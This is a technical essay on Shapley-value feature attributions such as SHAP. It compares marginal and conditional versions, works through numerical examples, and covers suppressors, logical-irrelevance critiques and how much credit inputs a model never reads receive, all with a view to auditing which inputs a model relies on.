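# Do conditional Shapley attributions give zero credit to inputs that add no information? Consequences for auditing what a model relies on

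## Shapley attributions and two ways of leaving an input out

A Shapley attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.8 when its average score is 0.5. The attribution splits the difference of 0.3 into one number for each input, such as income, age or postcode. Some of the numbers may be negative, but they add up to 0.3. The method uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Its best-known form is SHAP, a method and software package from 2017.

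Auditors use such scores to find out whether a deployed model relies on a particular input, meaning that the output would change if that input's value changed and the others stayed the same. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the example of a moving company whose hiring system takes in an applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two inputs correlate with each other and with being hired, so hiring rates alone cannot show which of them the system uses. The difference matters in law because a company that selects for lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

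An auditor would like an input that adds no information to score exactly zero. The two main versions of Shapley attributions are conditional and marginal. Conditional attributions give zero to an input that adds nothing to any set of the others. But they can give credit to an input that adds nothing once all the others are known, and to an input the model never uses, such as a copy of one it does use. Marginal attributions give zero to every input the model never uses, but computing them means running the model on combinations of input values that may never occur.

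### Dividing a total among players

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. A game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players, called a coalition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose employees are the players, where v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. The problem is to divide the profit of a fully staffed day among the employees.

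How much an employee adds to profit depends on who is already there. Suppose Ann alone would make 60, Ben alone 40, and the two together 80, because some of their customers overlap. Ann adds 60 if she arrives first and 40 if she arrives second, and Ben adds 40 or 20. To divide the profit, Shapley's method averages what each person adds over all possible orders of arrival, which gives Ann 50 and Ben 30. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random.

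For n players, player i's share is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The bracket on the right is what i adds by joining S. The fraction in front is the proportion of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, arriving first has weight 1/3, arriving last has weight 1/3, and each of the two ways of arriving second has weight 1/6. Datta and colleagues describe an equivalent lottery: draw the size of S uniformly from 0 to n − 1, then draw a coalition of that size uniformly. Each place in the queue therefore counts equally, and what a player adds to an empty room matters as much as what the player adds when everyone else is present.

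The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) state in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players and ∅ the empty coalition. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom, often called the dummy axiom, requires a share of zero for a player who changes no coalition's value by joining it. Linearity requires that a player's share in the sum of two games equal the sum of that player's shares in each. Shapley himself needed only three axioms, which Sobolev lists in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The first covers both efficiency and null players by requiring that the members of a group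 share exactly what the group is worth whenever everyone outside it adds nothing.

Datta and colleagues think linearity, one of the four properties, is hard to justify in their setting. They prefer a later characterisation by Peyton Young, which keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds monotonicity: a player who adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another must get at least as large a share in the first. It yields the same rule. The null-player property also follows directly from the formula, since an average of zeros is zero. A player can get a zero share without being a null player, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

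### From a model to a game

A model is a function f that takes a complete list of input values and returns a number, whereas a game needs a number for every subset of players. To treat the inputs as players, we must define the model's output when only the inputs in a subset S are present. For the full set, the output is f(x), the prediction under study. For smaller subsets, the model usually gives no output, because most models cannot run when an input such as the applicant's age is missing.

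One way around this is to train a separate model on every subset of inputs, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in their earlier work. Ten inputs already require about a thousand models. A worse problem for an auditor, which Chen and colleagues also raise, is that the retrained models differ from the one in use, so the scores no longer describe only that model.

Another way to leave an input out is to replace it with a fixed reference value. The attributions then depend heavily on that value. Chen and colleagues work through a linear model whose inputs are height, weight and gender, with zero as the reference value for each. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the model is rewritten to give the same predictions.

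Most work therefore averages over values that occur in the data. Write x for the list of values under study and X for a list drawn at random from the population. The subscript S picks out the inputs in S, and "rest" stands for all the others. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

and the conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal version keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in S, copies the remaining values from a randomly chosen person, and averages the model's output over many such people. Because the copied values all come from the same person each time, this preserves the correlations among the left-out inputs but not their correlations with the known inputs. The conditional version averages the model's outputs for people in the population who share the applicant's values on S. Suppose a health model takes in body weight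 and body mass index, and only the weight is known. The conditional version averages over the index values of people with that weight, while the marginal version averages over everyone's.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain the first name in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The marginal expectation is the program's average output if someone set the inputs in S by hand and left the others to vary as they usually do. This intervention changes the numbers that go into the program, not the people or objects they describe. The word "marginal" can also be confusing, because game theorists call what a player adds to a coalition its "marginal contribution", and both versions average such contributions. In "marginal Shapley value", the word refers to the marginal distribution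 of the left-out inputs, which is their overall distribution.

Both value functions equal the average prediction, E[f(X)], when no inputs are known, and f(x) when all inputs are known. The two versions therefore divide the same total, f(x) − E[f(X)], and can differ only in how they divide it among the inputs.

### A two-input example

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose the inputs are independent fair coin flips and both are 1. Before either input is known, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four equally likely combinations give 1. Once either input is known to be 1, the output must be 1. So whichever input is revealed first adds 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to the difference between 1 and 3/4.

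They chose the example because older methods, which left out one input at a time, would have assigned no importance to either input, since the output stays at 1 when only one is hidden. Averaging over all coalitions avoids this error.

Both value functions give the same result here, because the second coin's distribution given that the first came up 1 is the same as its overall distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove that the two versions coincide for every model when the inputs are independent.

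The two ways of leaving an input out can give different results for the same model when its two inputs agree 80 per cent of the time. In this example, both inputs are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each mixed combination has probability 0.1. The case to be explained is the one where the first input is 1 and the second is 0.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
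| v, nothing known | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| v, first input known to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v, second input known to be 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to the first input | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to the second input | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the third row. If the second input is 0, the output is 1 only when the first input is 1. The marginal rule uses the probability of this across the population, which is one half, while the conditional rule uses the probability among cases whose second input is 0, which is one fifth. Both columns of attributions add up to 0.4. Dependence does not always make the versions differ. When both inputs are 1 they agree, because a single known 1 determines the output under either rule.

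### The origin of SHAP

The first methods of this kind did not condition on anything. Štrumbelj and Kononenko filled in left-out inputs from a uniform distribution over their possible values. Datta and colleagues drew replacement values from the population, independently of the individual's other inputs, to break the correlations between inputs. In their example, an analyst finds that a hiring system approves 20 per cent of women. Replacing every woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves the approvals unchanged, while doing the same to lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 per cent. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the system's decisions about women more than gender does.

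In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) extended the work of Štrumbelj and Kononenko under the name "expectation Shapley" values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP as the Shapley value of a conditional expectation. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, the same paper proposed assuming that the inputs are independent. Under that assumption the conditional expectation becomes the marginal one, and the algorithms that rely on it compute marginal values. For a linear model, an input with weight w then gets w times the difference between its value and its average, and correlations between inputs do not affect this attribution.

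SHAP was thus originally defined conditionally but calculated marginally. The two versions give the same scores as long as the independence assumption holds. Otherwise, estimating the conditional version more accurately can move the scores away from the marginal ones, and researchers soon disagreed over whether that was an improvement. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal approximation had been the right quantity all along. Programs now return either version, depending on the software and its settings.

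### Properties of v and properties of f

Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP by appealing to the uniqueness theorem. The theorem is sound, but it only determines how to divide the gains once v is fixed, and every choice of v has its own Shapley value that satisfies all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the difficulty by distinguishing the model f, whose prediction people want explained, from the set function v, which the analyst builds from f and a distribution. People naturally read the axioms as guarantees about f, but a property of f may not carry over to v.

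Two of the four properties, efficiency and linearity, carry over. By efficiency, the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output minus its expected output. Linearity holds because expectations, conditional or not, are linear, so for a fixed list of inputs, an input's attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each. Sundararajan and Najmi report that linearity fails for the conditional version, but their example treats each of two functions as having one input and their sum as having two, so the players differ between games. Linearity holds if both inputs are players in every game.

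Symmetry does not carry over from f to v, even when the inputs are independent. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is either 1 or 2, and the first is 2 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The model treats the two inputs alike, but when both are 2, the first gets an attribution of 0.1 and the second 0.5 under both the marginal and conditional rules. Sundararajan and Najmi, who devised the example in general form, count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the second value is further from its average and so accounts for more of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Their reading is better because attributions divide up that difference, and the symmetry axiom applies to v, which is not symmetric here even though f is.

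The null-player axiom guarantees a score of zero to an input that doesn't change the value of any coalition. Under the conditional value function, an input that f never reads can still change a coalition's value v, so the axiom doesn't guarantee that such an input scores zero.

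## Five meanings of "adds no information", and which of them earn zero

An auditor who says that an input "adds no information" is usually talking about the model or the data, but the null-player axiom applies to the value function v. The phrase can mean at least five things. One guarantees a marginal score of zero, another guarantees a conditional score of zero, and the other three guarantee neither.

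### The definitions

An input is *unread* if changing its value never changes the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) defines this formally as f(x) = f(y) for any two lists x and y that differ only in that input. It calls such an input an "independent variable" of f, which is unrelated to statistical independence. Whether an input is unread depends only on the function, not on the data.

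An input is *uninformative alone* if learning its value, and nothing else, leaves the expected output where it was:

E[ f(X) | X_i ] = E[ f(X) ].

Anyone who screens inputs one at a time for a relationship with the model's predictions is testing for something close to this.

An input is *redundant* if the other inputs determine the output, so that E[ f(X) | all inputs but X_i ] = f(X). Every unread input is redundant, but so are some inputs that the model reads. For example, if a model averages the readings of two thermometers that always agree, each reading is redundant because the other determines the average.

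An input is *uninformative in every coalition* if, whichever other inputs are known, learning this one as well leaves the expected output unchanged:

E[ f(X) | X_S, X_i ] = E[ f(X) | X_S ] for every set S that does not contain i.

The condition implies that the input is uninformative on its own (when S is empty) and redundant (when S contains all the other inputs). It also covers every set in between.

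The last meaning comes from logic and concerns a single prediction. A set of inputs fixes a prediction if the output stays the same whenever those inputs keep their current values, whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if none of its proper subsets fixes the prediction. An input is *logically irrelevant* to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal set. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone under 18 and otherwise approves people with high incomes. For a 16-year-old with a high income, age alone fixes the refusal, and income is logically irrelevant to it, although income decides the outcome for every adult. An input is logically irrelevant to every possible prediction exactly when it is unread.

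| What "adds no information" means | Is the marginal score always zero? | Is the conditional score always zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Unread by the model | Yes | No |
| Uninformative alone | No | No |
| Redundant given all the others | No | No |
| Uninformative in every coalition | No | Yes |
| Logically irrelevant to the prediction | No | No |

### The two guarantees

If the model does not read input i, then adding i to any coalition S without it leaves the marginal v unchanged. v(S) uses a random person's value of i and v(S ∪ {i}) uses the applicant's, but the lists are otherwise the same, so the model's average output is equal for both. Because this holds for every S, i is a null player and its marginal score is zero.

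The argument fails for the conditional version because adding i to the known inputs changes which people the average includes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the simplest case. The model returns X₁ and never reads a correlated input X₂, but X₂ can still get a non-zero conditional score.

By definition, an input that is uninformative in every coalition leaves every conditional v(S) unchanged when it joins S, so it is a null player and its conditional score is zero. Its marginal score may still be nonzero, because the marginal version also runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, where the input may matter.

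### Can a zero be read backwards?

An auditor cannot infer from a score of zero on a single prediction that the input adds nothing, because the input's positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) construct a family of counterexamples in *The Explanation Game*. The model has two inputs, which are independent fair coin flips, and a parameter α, which can be any nonzero number. It returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. For the prediction at (1, 1), the expected output is 1 − α with neither input known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1 + α with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. So x₁ adds α if it is revealed first and subtracts α if it is revealed second, which average to a score of exactly zero. x₂ adds 2α if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its score is α. Since the inputs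 are independent, the marginal and conditional scores are the same. Knowing that x₁ = 1 is enough to determine the output, yet x₁ scores zero, while the score of x₂ can be made as large as one likes by changing α.

The positive and negative contributions cancel here because learning an input can move the expected output either way. In a game where no player ever takes anything away, cancellation is impossible. Shapley effects come from such a game. They divide the variance of the model's output over a whole dataset, and the value of a coalition is the variance that its members explain:

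v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] ).

By the law of total variance, what input i adds to S is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[ ( E[ f(X) | X_S, X_i ] − E[ f(X) | X_S ] )² ].

The right-hand side is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two expectations are equal with probability 1. A Shapley effect is a sum of these terms with positive weights, so if it is zero, every term is zero and the input is uninformative in every coalition. The converse therefore holds for Shapley effects.

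Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, had already pointed out that no input can get a negative share. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the game as monotonic, meaning that adding inputs to a coalition never lowers its value. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) stresses that the monotonicity argument still holds when the inputs are dependent, whereas some other ways of splitting variance fail in that case.

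If an input's conditional attribution is zero in every case, the input is uninformative in every coalition. This follows from the result for Shapley effects. An input's Shapley effect equals the average over the dataset of its conditional attribution times the model's output, because for any S, the average of f(X) times E[ f(X) | X_S ] equals the average of E[ f(X) | X_S ]². Attributions that are all zero therefore give a Shapley effect of zero. A zero for a single applicant is weaker evidence, because it can result from cancellation.

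### An input that passes both of the usual checks

Someone who suspects that an input is useless would naturally check whether it predicts the output on its own, and whether the output becomes less predictable when only that input is missing. An input can look useless on both checks and still earn conditional credit.

Let X₂ and X₃ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let X₁ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The model returns X₁. X₃ is uninformative on its own, because X₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X₃ is. It is also redundant, since X₁ gives the output directly, and unread, since the model uses only X₁.

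But X₃ is informative to someone who knows X₂ and not X₁. Consider the six orders in which the three inputs can arrive. The expected output stays at 1/2 until either X₁ or both of the coins have arrived, and then it jumps to x₁. In four of the orders, X₁ comes first or second and causes the jump. In the order X₂, X₃, X₁ the jump comes with X₃, and in the order X₃, X₂, X₁ it comes with X₂. The conditional attributions are therefore

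- 2/3 of (x₁ − 1/2) for X₁,
- 1/6 of (x₁ − 1/2) for each of X₂ and X₃.

When the output is 1, these come to 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. The marginal version gives the whole 1/2 to X₁. *Null importance* (2026) describes how, in general, an input that adds nothing when all the others are available can still contribute to smaller coalitions, which the Shapley value also averages over.

The example also shows that no rule can give every redundant input zero if its scores must add up to the prediction's difference from the average. All three inputs are redundant here, including X₁, which the two coins determine. If each scored zero, the scores would add up to 0, but they must add up to 1/2 or −1/2.

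By the same reasoning, inputs that are uninformative alone can get nonzero credit. Suppose a model reads only the two coins and returns their XOR. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the output, yet the two scores must add up to 1/2 or −1/2. Both versions give each coin half of that, since the coins are independent. Martin and Haufe, whose work on suppressors comes next, argue that one-at-a-time measures miss such inputs. The XOR supports their conclusion, but their own example, the product of two fair 0/1 coins, does not, because learning that one coin is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

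### Suppressors

Statisticians call an input a suppressor if it carries no information about the quantity of interest by itself and is useful only because it cancels noise in another input. In an example from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and so diagnose the disease more accurately than from the marker alone.

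In a numerical version, the signal Y and the disturbance H are independent and standard normal. The model takes inputs X₁ = Y + H and X₂ = H and returns X₁ − X₂, which equals Y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same construction to show that weights of 1 and −1 make the two inputs look equally important, although the second carries only the disturbance.

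Suppose the signal is y and the disturbance is h. The marginal attributions follow from the rule for linear models: X₁ gets y + h and X₂ gets −h. For the conditional version, the expected output is 0 when nothing is known. Given only X₁, the best estimate of the signal is half of the total, (y + h)/2, because signal and disturbance have the same variance. Given only X₂, it is still 0, and given both it is y. Averaging over the two orders gives

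- (3y + h)/4 for X₁,
- (y − h)/4 for X₂.

X₂ is uninformative alone, yet both versions give it a non-zero score in most cases. Its conditional score is zero, though, when y = h. If both are 1, then X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1. Someone who sees only X₁ attributes half of it to the signal and guesses 1, which happens to be right, so learning X₂ changes nothing. X₂ is a null player for this one prediction, so its zero doesn't come from contributions cancelling. Yet the model relies on X₂, since changing it from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. Marginal scores can also be zero by accident, as X₂'s is whenever h = 0, its average. Over the whole dataset the accident disappears, and X₂'s Shapley effect is a quarter of the variance.

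Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should get any credit. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that such credit misleads people who use attributions to check a model or to learn about the world. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a fasting glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but the ordinary Shapley values still associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, because a large breakfast explains a high reading. With their numbers, a reading of 130 makes diabetes almost certain after 20 units of carbohydrate but only about 20% likely after 60. A reader of the scores could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

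Statisticians call the mechanism collider bias: two unrelated causes become related among cases that share the same effect. To avoid it, Martin and Haufe change how the inputs in a coalition enter the calculation. They observe the value of the input under study, as before, but they treat the inputs in S as if someone had set them by hand, which the causal literature writes as "do". An input's contribution to S becomes

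E[ Y | X_i, do(X_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S) ].

If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer reflects breakfast or diabetes, and knowing about breakfast gives no information about diabetes. The breakfast input therefore gets zero credit. Martin and Haufe prove that an input always gets zero if every path between it and the outcome is blocked in the causal graph of the data.

They tested the method on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight inputs each, measuring how accounting for a second input changed the regression coefficient of the first. When the second input was mainly a common effect of the first input and the outcome, conditioning on it usually moved the coefficient far from its value in a regression on the first input alone, while intervening to set it left the coefficient unchanged. In a simulated diabetes dataset with body mass index, blood glucose and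 average blood sugar, the ordinary Shapley values associated a high body mass index negatively with diabetes, and the causal ones associated it positively. The differences were milder in real measurements of protein concentrations, where the ordinary values blurred or reversed a slight positive association for one protein and the causal ones preserved it.

One drawback of the method, which Martin and Haufe accept, is that its scores do not generally add up, because it treats the input under study differently from the coalition it joins. In the X₁ − X₂ example, if X₂ is a cause of X₁, the causal score of X₂ is zero and that of X₁ is still (3y + h)/4, so the remaining (y − h)/4 is assigned to neither input. The method also needs a correct causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of an input and a coalition.

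Martin and Haufe explain the outcome Y rather than the output of a given model, which matters more for an audit. Their Shapley values measure what an input reveals about whether the patient has diabetes. A fitted model that takes both glucose and breakfast as inputs does use breakfast, and with the glucose reading held fixed, a larger breakfast lowers its estimate. A negative score for breakfast describes that model correctly, but reading it as a fact about nutrition would be a mistake.

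In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) extend the objection to legally protected attributes. They write that a high score for such an attribute does not necessarily mean that the method "uses" it for prediction, because the model may only be using it to remove related variance from other inputs. This is a narrow sense of "use". In the disease-marker case, changing the patient's recorded sex while keeping the marker fixed changes the estimate, so the model relies on sex. Wilming and colleagues themselves say that the suppressor's non-zero coefficient proves that it influences the prediction. An auditor may well decide that relying on sex to set a sex-specific baseline is legitimate, and even desirable, but the model still relies on it.

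### Logical irrelevance

The definition of logical irrelevance is part of a line of criticism that rejects every version of SHAP scores. In a small example of the problem, a model takes two independent fair coin flips as inputs and gives the following outputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

At (1, 1), the value of x₁ fixes the output at 1, so x₂ is logically irrelevant. The average output is 1.25, which falls to 1 if only x₁ is known and to 0.5 if only x₂ is known. So x₁ gets half of −0.25 plus half of 0.5, which is 0.125, and x₂ gets half of −0.75, which is −0.375. The irrelevant input's score is three times the relevant one's in absolute value. Both versions give these scores because the inputs are independent.

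Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, began this criticism by counting cases in which irrelevant inputs score higher than relevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, presented a decision tree whose highest-scoring input is irrelevant to the prediction. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they answered the complaint that such examples are artificial by reporting misleading scores on publicly available classifiers. Another complaint was that the examples depend on functions that jump between a few values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presented a continuous function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Its only relevant input scores 0 and its irrelevant input scores 0.5. They concluded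 that researchers ought to reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

The examples are correct, but they count against one reading of the scores, not against the arithmetic. The attributions at (1, 1) divide up the difference between the output there, 1, and the average output, 1.25. Much of that average comes from the output of 3, which x₂ = 1 rules out. Learning that x₂ = 1 therefore gives information about the output as long as x₁ is unknown. The score of −0.375 reflects the effect of x₂ when x₁ = 0. In the lending example, the 16-year-old's high income gets a positive score for the same reason, although no income would have changed the refusal.

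An auditor can conclude from a non-zero marginal score that the model reads the input somewhere, because unread inputs always get a marginal score of zero. But the auditor cannot conclude that the input made any difference to the result for the person in question, which may be all that matters to someone contesting a refusal.

The critics' own remedy keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the value function. In Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, the main proposal is

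v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S fix the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For a numerical output, a tolerance sets how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction. With this value function, an input scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant. The proof resembles the one for Shapley effects. Any set that fixes the prediction still fixes it when more inputs are added, so an input adds either 0 or 1 to a set's value, and it scores zero only if it always adds 0. If an input adds 1 to some set S, then S fixes the prediction only with that input included, so any minimal set inside the enlarged set must contain the input. Conversely, an input that belongs to a minimal set adds 1 when it joins the rest of that set. In the table above, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

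Unlike the original scores, these are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits on which the original scores can be computed efficiently, which means an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

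They also tried a simpler change, which keeps the SHAP software as it is but replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if the prediction is the same as the one under study and 0 if not. On six decision trees from their earlier critique, the standard software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none. However, this change comes without a guarantee, and the trees came from work designed to expose the fault.

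For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, a program that checks only a sample of cases to see whether a set of inputs fixes the prediction. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, scoring the overlap among the top five inputs from 0 to 1. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data, which has only four inputs to rank, to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They take the disagreement as evidence that SHAP misleads. It does show that the two programs measure different things, but nuSHAP is not a safe standard either. In a sparse sample, a set of inputs can appear to fix the prediction merely because no other case has the same values for those inputs. And if the sample contains only real data, a copy of an input fixes the prediction there just as well as the original does. If a model returns X₁ and ignores an exact copy X₂, each would get half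 the credit.

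## Conditional credit for inputs the model never reads

Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's income but ignores their rent, and people with higher incomes tend to pay higher rents. Under the conditional version, if a high rent is known first, it raises the expected score, because most people who pay such rents have high incomes. If income is known first, it determines the score, and rent adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so rent is credited with half of what it adds when it is known first.

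With more inputs, an unread input can receive credit in any order that places it before the inputs it helps to predict. Once every input the model reads is known, the output is fixed, so adding an unread input changes nothing.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove a general formula for two inputs. If a model reads only X₁, the conditional attribution to X₂ is

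φ₂ = ½ ( E[ f(X) | X₂ = x₂ ] − E[ f(X) ] ).

The unread input gets a non-zero score whenever knowing its value alone changes the expected output. The formula does not include the applicant's own value of X₁.

### An exact copy

In the simplest case, from Janzing and colleagues, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ always equals X₁, and the model returns x₁.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
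| v, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v, only X₁ known | x₁ | x₁ |
| v, only X₂ known | 1/2 | x₁ |
| v, both known | x₁ | x₁ |
| Attribution to X₁ | x₁ − 1/2 | x₁/2 − 1/4 |
| Attribution to X₂ | 0 | x₁/2 − 1/4 |

As in the earlier two-coin example, the versions differ only in the third row. Knowing X₂ means knowing X₁, so under the conditional rule X₂ moves the expected output from 1/2 to x₁ if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives X₂, the copy the model never reads, half of the total credit. Its share is x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when the output is 0.

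Janzing and colleagues consider this result worrisome because users expect an input that the function ignores to score zero. But they note that it breaks no Shapley axiom, since X₂ changes v. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees that no axiom is broken but rejects the conditional version on causal grounds. In fact, once the analyst has chosen the conditional value function, the axioms require the copy to get credit. X₁ and X₂ add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to x₁ − 1/2.

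### Correlated inputs

Most unread inputs are not exact copies of anything. Rozenfeld works out the conditional attributions for a linear model, β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁).

These hold for jointly normal inputs, where the best guess of one input is ρ times the other. The first term in each line is the marginal attribution. The second comes from the correlation, and it moves credit from one input to the other without changing the total. If the model does not read X₂, then β₂ = 0 and

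φ₁ = β₁x₁ − (ρ/2)β₁x₂,

φ₂ = (ρ/2)β₁x₂.

Let X₁ be income and X₂ rent, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with β₁ = 10 and ρ = 0.6. An applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average and whose rent is two above scores 10 points more than the average applicant. The marginal version gives all 10 points to income. The conditional version gives 4 to income and 6 to rent. Rent, which the model never reads, gets more credit because this applicant's income, though above average, is lower than expected for someone with this rent.

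An applicant with the same rent and an exactly average income gets an average score, yet rent still gets 6 points and income gets −6. Given only the rent, the expected score is 12 points above average, and adding the income brings it back to average. If income is added first, neither input changes the expected score. Someone who read these attributions as a description of the model would conclude that the high rent had helped the applicant and the average income had hurt, but the model would have given the same score at any rent.

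### Shapley's joke

The same thing happens when the Shapley value divides variance over a whole dataset. It came up in sensitivity analysis, the study of which uncertain inputs drive the variation in a simulation's output. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, take a model that returns X₁, together with an unread X₂, where both are standard normal with correlation ρ. X₁ explains all of the variance. X₂ alone explains a fraction ρ², and it explains nothing further once X₁ is known. The Shapley effects are therefore

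1 − ρ²/2 for X₁ and ρ²/2 for X₂.

At a correlation of 0.3 the unread input gets 4.5 per cent of the variance, at 0.6 it gets 18 per cent, and at 0.9 it gets 40.5 per cent. As the correlation approaches 1, its share approaches the half that the exact copy received. Herin and colleagues report that researchers in the field call this "Shapley's joke".

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) represents the variance that two inputs explain in a linear regression as two overlapping circles. One part belongs to the first input alone, another to the second alone, and either input could explain the overlap. The Shapley rule splits the overlap equally between the two inputs. When the model returns X₁, the unread input has no part of its own, but the overlap is ρ², so the unread input gets ρ²/2.

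Two older measures, the first-order and total Sobol' indices, give the two terms of this average separately. An input's first-order index is the fraction of variance that it explains alone, and its total index is the fraction left unexplained when only that input is missing. For the unread X₂, they are ρ² and 0. Iooss and Prieur interpret these values to mean that X₂ matters only because of its correlation with X₁. An analyst cannot tell this from the Shapley effect alone, because an input that the model reads could also have a share of 18 per cent.

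In simple models, the credit given to an unread input is taken from the input it correlates with. Herin and colleagues take a model that returns X₁ + X₂, where the two are independent, and add an unread X₃ that has correlation ρ with X₁ and none with X₂. The shares are 1/2 − ρ²/4 for X₁, ρ²/4 for X₃ and 1/2 for X₂, which is the same share X₂ would get without X₃.

Conditional Shapley values can also credit inputs further back in a chain. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome depends directly only on X₃. Both earlier inputs are redundant once X₃ is known, but they still get positive Shapley values. Suppose a model returns X₃, and X₁ and the two noise terms each have variance 1. The output's variance is then 3, of which X₁ alone explains 1 and X₂ alone explains 2. The Shapley effects are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃,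 so the two inputs the model never reads are credited with 39 per cent of the variance.

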